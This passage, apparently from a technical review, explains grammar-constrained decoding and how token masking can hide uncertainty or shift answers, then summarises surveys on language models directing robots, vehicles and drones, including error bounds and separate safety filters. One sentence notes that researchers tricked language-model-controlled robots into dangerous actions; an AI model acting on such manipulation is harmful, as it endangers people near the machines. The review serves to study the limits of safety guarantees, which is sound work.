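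Suppose a shop's software requires the field "refund" to be either "yes" or "no", and the model gives "maybe" a probability of 0.5, "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.2. The mask removes "maybe" and rescales the other two, so "yes" rises to 0.6 and "no" to 0.4. The software will always receive a permitted word, but that word may be wrong. The mask also hides that the model's most probable answer was "maybe".

This method passes the three-part test for robust control, but only for the format. The uncertainty set includes every prompt and every random draw, the criterion is that the text obeys the grammar, and the proof is that the software never allows a forbidden token. The developer still has to make sure the reply is not cut off. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter masks tokens in the same way, but its weakness is that it relies on a classifier to decide which are acceptable, whereas a program can check a format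 exactly.

Masking can also change which answers the model gives. Suppose a reply begins with A 90 per cent of the time and with B 10 per cent. Without masking, only 1 per cent of the model's continuations after A are valid, while all those after B are. If the model wrote freely and the developer discarded invalid replies, about 92 per cent of the rest would begin with B. With masking, 90 per cent would begin with A, because the software checks only that some valid continuation exists, not how likely the model is to write one.

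### Language models that direct machines

Physical systems offer another place for hard constraints. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey the use of language models to direct robots, vehicles, power grids and other machines. They divide the systems by how close the language model is to the moving parts:

- The model writes a plan or control program in advance, and engineers verify it with conventional tools before using it. Du and Chan consider this the largest group of methods ready for immediate deployment.
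- The model adjusts goals or settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with a stability proof keeps the machine steady.
- The model chooses the machine's actions directly. These systems have the weakest guarantees.

In the second arrangement, a mistake by the language model reaches the machine only through the controller's settings. If a setting is wrong by δ, and the controller's command changes by at most L for each unit of change in the setting, then

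error in the command ≤ L·|δ|.

Suppose the model outputs a speed of 21 metres per second when the correct speed is 20, and L is 0.1. The command is then wrong by at most 0.1. If the conventional loop tolerates disturbances of that size, the machine remains stable. If the model produces no output in time, the controller keeps the previous setting.

Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem because nobody has a general bound on δ. Language models can state high probabilities for wrong answers, so those probabilities can't be used to tell how large the models' errors might be.

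A safety filter can check each command before it reaches the motors. In two systems for drone swarms, SwarmGPT and SkySim, a language model proposes the flight and a separate program prevents collisions. Du and Chan regard such filters as indispensable, partly because researchers have tricked robots controlled by language models into dangerous actions. A filter enforces only the constraints engineers have written down, so one that prevents collisions cannot detect whether the drones are flying to the wrong place.

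Du and Chan describe much of the evidence as demonstration-level. A demonstration shows that a system can work, but not how often it would fail over months of ordinary use. The outside tests of steering leave a similar gap because they used openly available models in research setups, not commercial products.

### How surveys judge the field

In *When control meets large language models* (February 2026), Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues reviewed the use of control theory on language models. They conclude that "true control with enforceable hard constraints and verifiable guarantees remains largely unrealized". In their view, most steering methods push hidden states in a useful direction without ensuring that the output meets the constraint. They also see no good general method for deciding when and how strongly to intervene.

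Nosrati and colleagues nevertheless credit LiSeCo with "provable guarantees". This is compatible with their general verdict if the guarantee covers only the probe reading, and they do say that LiSeCo depends on supervised probes and representative training data. Grammar-constrained decoding is an exception to that verdict, but only for constraints that a program can check exactly.

Du and Chan reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 about language models that direct machines. They found almost no stability proofs that include the language model and observed that guarantees tend to weaken as systems become more capable. They also found no standard benchmark for such systems. Existing partial benchmarks measure whether a robot follows instructions or a car completes its route, but not whether the control loop stays stable when the language model makes a mistake.
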